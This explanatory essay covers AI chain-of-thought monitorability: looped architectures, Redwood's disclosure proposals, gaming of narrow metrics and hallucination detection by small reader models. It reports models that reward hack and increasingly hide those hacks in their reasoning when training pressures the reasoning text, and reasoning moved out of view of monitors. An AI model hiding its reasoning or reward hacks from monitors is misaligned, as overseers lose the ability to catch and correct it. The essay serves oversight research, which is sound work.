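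OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If actual misbehaviour also halved, the undetected amount would fall unless the share that monitors miss at least doubled, for example from 10 to 20 percent. The overview doesn't give this share for either model.

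A model can receive fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because its misbehaviour is harder to notice, and a count of flags can't distinguish between the two. Astra's reasoning reveals less, which could make its misbehaviour harder to notice, but OpenAI's other alignment tests support the explanation that it misbehaves less.

It isn't clear how much of the change comes from looping. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), some architectural changes, and lower perplexity after pretraining, make models better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give them more control over what they write. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

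Outside tests also support this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening in the frontier models the UK AI Security Institute has tested, some faster than expected.

OpenAI's limit on looping is the closest public case of a developer using monitorability as a design criterion. Pachocki gave a rough figure for depth, but no rule for how much would be too much. Public examples involving ordinary factual errors are harder to find.

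### What researchers ask developers to disclose

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made an early, modest request that frontier developers consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pachocki was a member, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

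In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research says it wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes covered partly because a company can drop a design more cheaply before it has invested heavily in it.

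Companies could also report how well their models perform without a chain of thought, relative to their overall capability. If a new design improves this performance much more than it improves overall capability, that suggests the design moves reasoning out of the chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, similarly asks all frontier companies to publish how reasoning without a chain of thought changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

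Redwood also asks companies to share their evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts examine the unredacted results and run their own experiments. It wants each company to publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture can be monitored safely after all, and how it will trade performance against monitorability.

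This proposal lets each company decide which trade-off to accept. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues for a stricter rule, that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Taken literally, that would rule out model B even if its error rate were 3 percent and fewer of its errors went undetected than model A's. A strict rule makes more sense for rare disasters, where nobody can estimate the error rate or the share caught well enough to calculate how many errors would go undetected.

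### Narrow measures and gaming

Every measure in this field covers only part of the problem. Carmichael's observability score doesn't predict how well hallucination probes work, and opaque serial depth gives no information about honest factual mistakes. A company that chose designs using only one of these measures could end up with a model that scores well but is no easier to check.

Training directly on such a measure can make a model harder to monitor. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning text in a small run that wasn't part of any released model. Reward hacks are solutions that exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of them that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent at the end, even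 though a count of suspicious words in the reasoning would have shown an improvement.

It is sensible to keep the test separate from training and to use more than one detector to measure the share of errors caught on new questions. Depth is harder to game through training because the model's design determines it, but a company could still report a misleadingly low depth by finding an unusually shallow circuit for its own model. To address this, Redwood proposes publishing the method, applying the same simplifications to open models, and reporting depth as a multiple of the open models' depth.

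### Is training more important?

Earlier comparisons give this objection some support. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B share a layout but differ widely in observability. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

Training can also restore some of what it has damaged. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity it rewards is mutual information:

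I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Here H is entropy. If a reader thinks a safe and an unsafe response are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the reasoning makes one of them 90 percent likely, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, so the reasoning has supplied 0.37 nats of information. The method needs no labels. It also uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

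The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after compression, training to evade a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It improved monitorability in all three. It also helped text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses in models without such damage.

All three of those problems came from training. It is harder to say whether the same method could recover reasoning that a looped model never writes down. A developer can repeat a late training stage fairly cheaply, but changing the number of layers or loops usually means pretraining again. That is a good reason to consider architecture early, even if training turns out to have the larger effect.

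### Trade secrets

Redwood concedes that its proposals would involve sharing some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. The amount could be small, because a single depth figure doesn't reveal how a company arranged its layers. Redwood suggests that an outside evaluator could verify the figure without seeing the architecture, through employee interviews and a channel for whistleblowers.

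Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 shows that a company can disclose a model's depth relative to another's without publishing the design. Outsiders would have learned more from a comparison with an open model. A company's policy on trade-offs and the share of its research spending that goes to risky architectures would probably be more sensitive, since they reveal what it plans to build next.

A customer who cares about factual errors needs much less information. Each model's error rate, along with the share of errors that a few standard detectors catch and their false-alarm rates, would be enough for the calculation with models A and B. Sharing these figures would not reveal anything about the models' layers. The customer could also measure them independently, at least for detectors that work from text.

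### Letting another model check

A model's monitorability matters less if a separate model can read its answers and find the errors. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested this kind of error detection with seven open models as readers. Each reader processed a source document, a question and an answer written by another model. A classifier then looked for hallucinations using the reader's internal activations, including how much each attention head attended to the source.

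The main test was RAGTruth, which contains answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The last column shows balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection Singh and colleagues kept out of training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers passed.

| Reader | AUROC, RAGTruth | Balanced accuracy, LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.825 | 67.8% |
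| Pythia 1.4B | 0.819 | 68.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.814 | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.824 | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.819 | 68.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.837 | 69.9% |

The readers' AUROC on RAGTruth varies by only 2.3 points across an eighteen-fold range of sizes. Pythia 1.4B performs about as well as the other readers, although its layout is one that Carmichael found had lost observability. A 0.5-billion-parameter reader needs less than 1 percent as much computation per token as a 70-billion-parameter model, so a small reader could add very little computation.

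Part of the similarity comes from the method, because every classifier also received three features that depend little on the reader: the score of a separate hallucination detector, the relative length of the answer, and its word overlap with the source. Singh and colleagues found that attention features were by far the most important in one component of their classifier, but they would need to remove the shared features to show how much the readers contribute.

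Which model wrote the answers also made little difference. With Qwen2.5 7B as the reader, AUROC ranged from 0.821 for answers from Llama 2 70B to 0.849 for answers from GPT-4. This is encouraging for anyone who must use a closed model. But the models that wrote the answers are several generations old, and newer ones may make subtler errors.

The readers performed worse on unfamiliar material. On LLM-AggreFact, all seven scored 5 to 8 points below MiniCheck-FT5, a dedicated fact-checking model with a balanced accuracy of 75 percent. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, because they had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters and the new documents averaged about 3,000. They expect retraining on longer texts to remove most of it.

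The method also needs a source document that contains the answer. Without one, a small reader model would need to have learned the answer in training, so the user still depends on signals from the model that wrote the answer.
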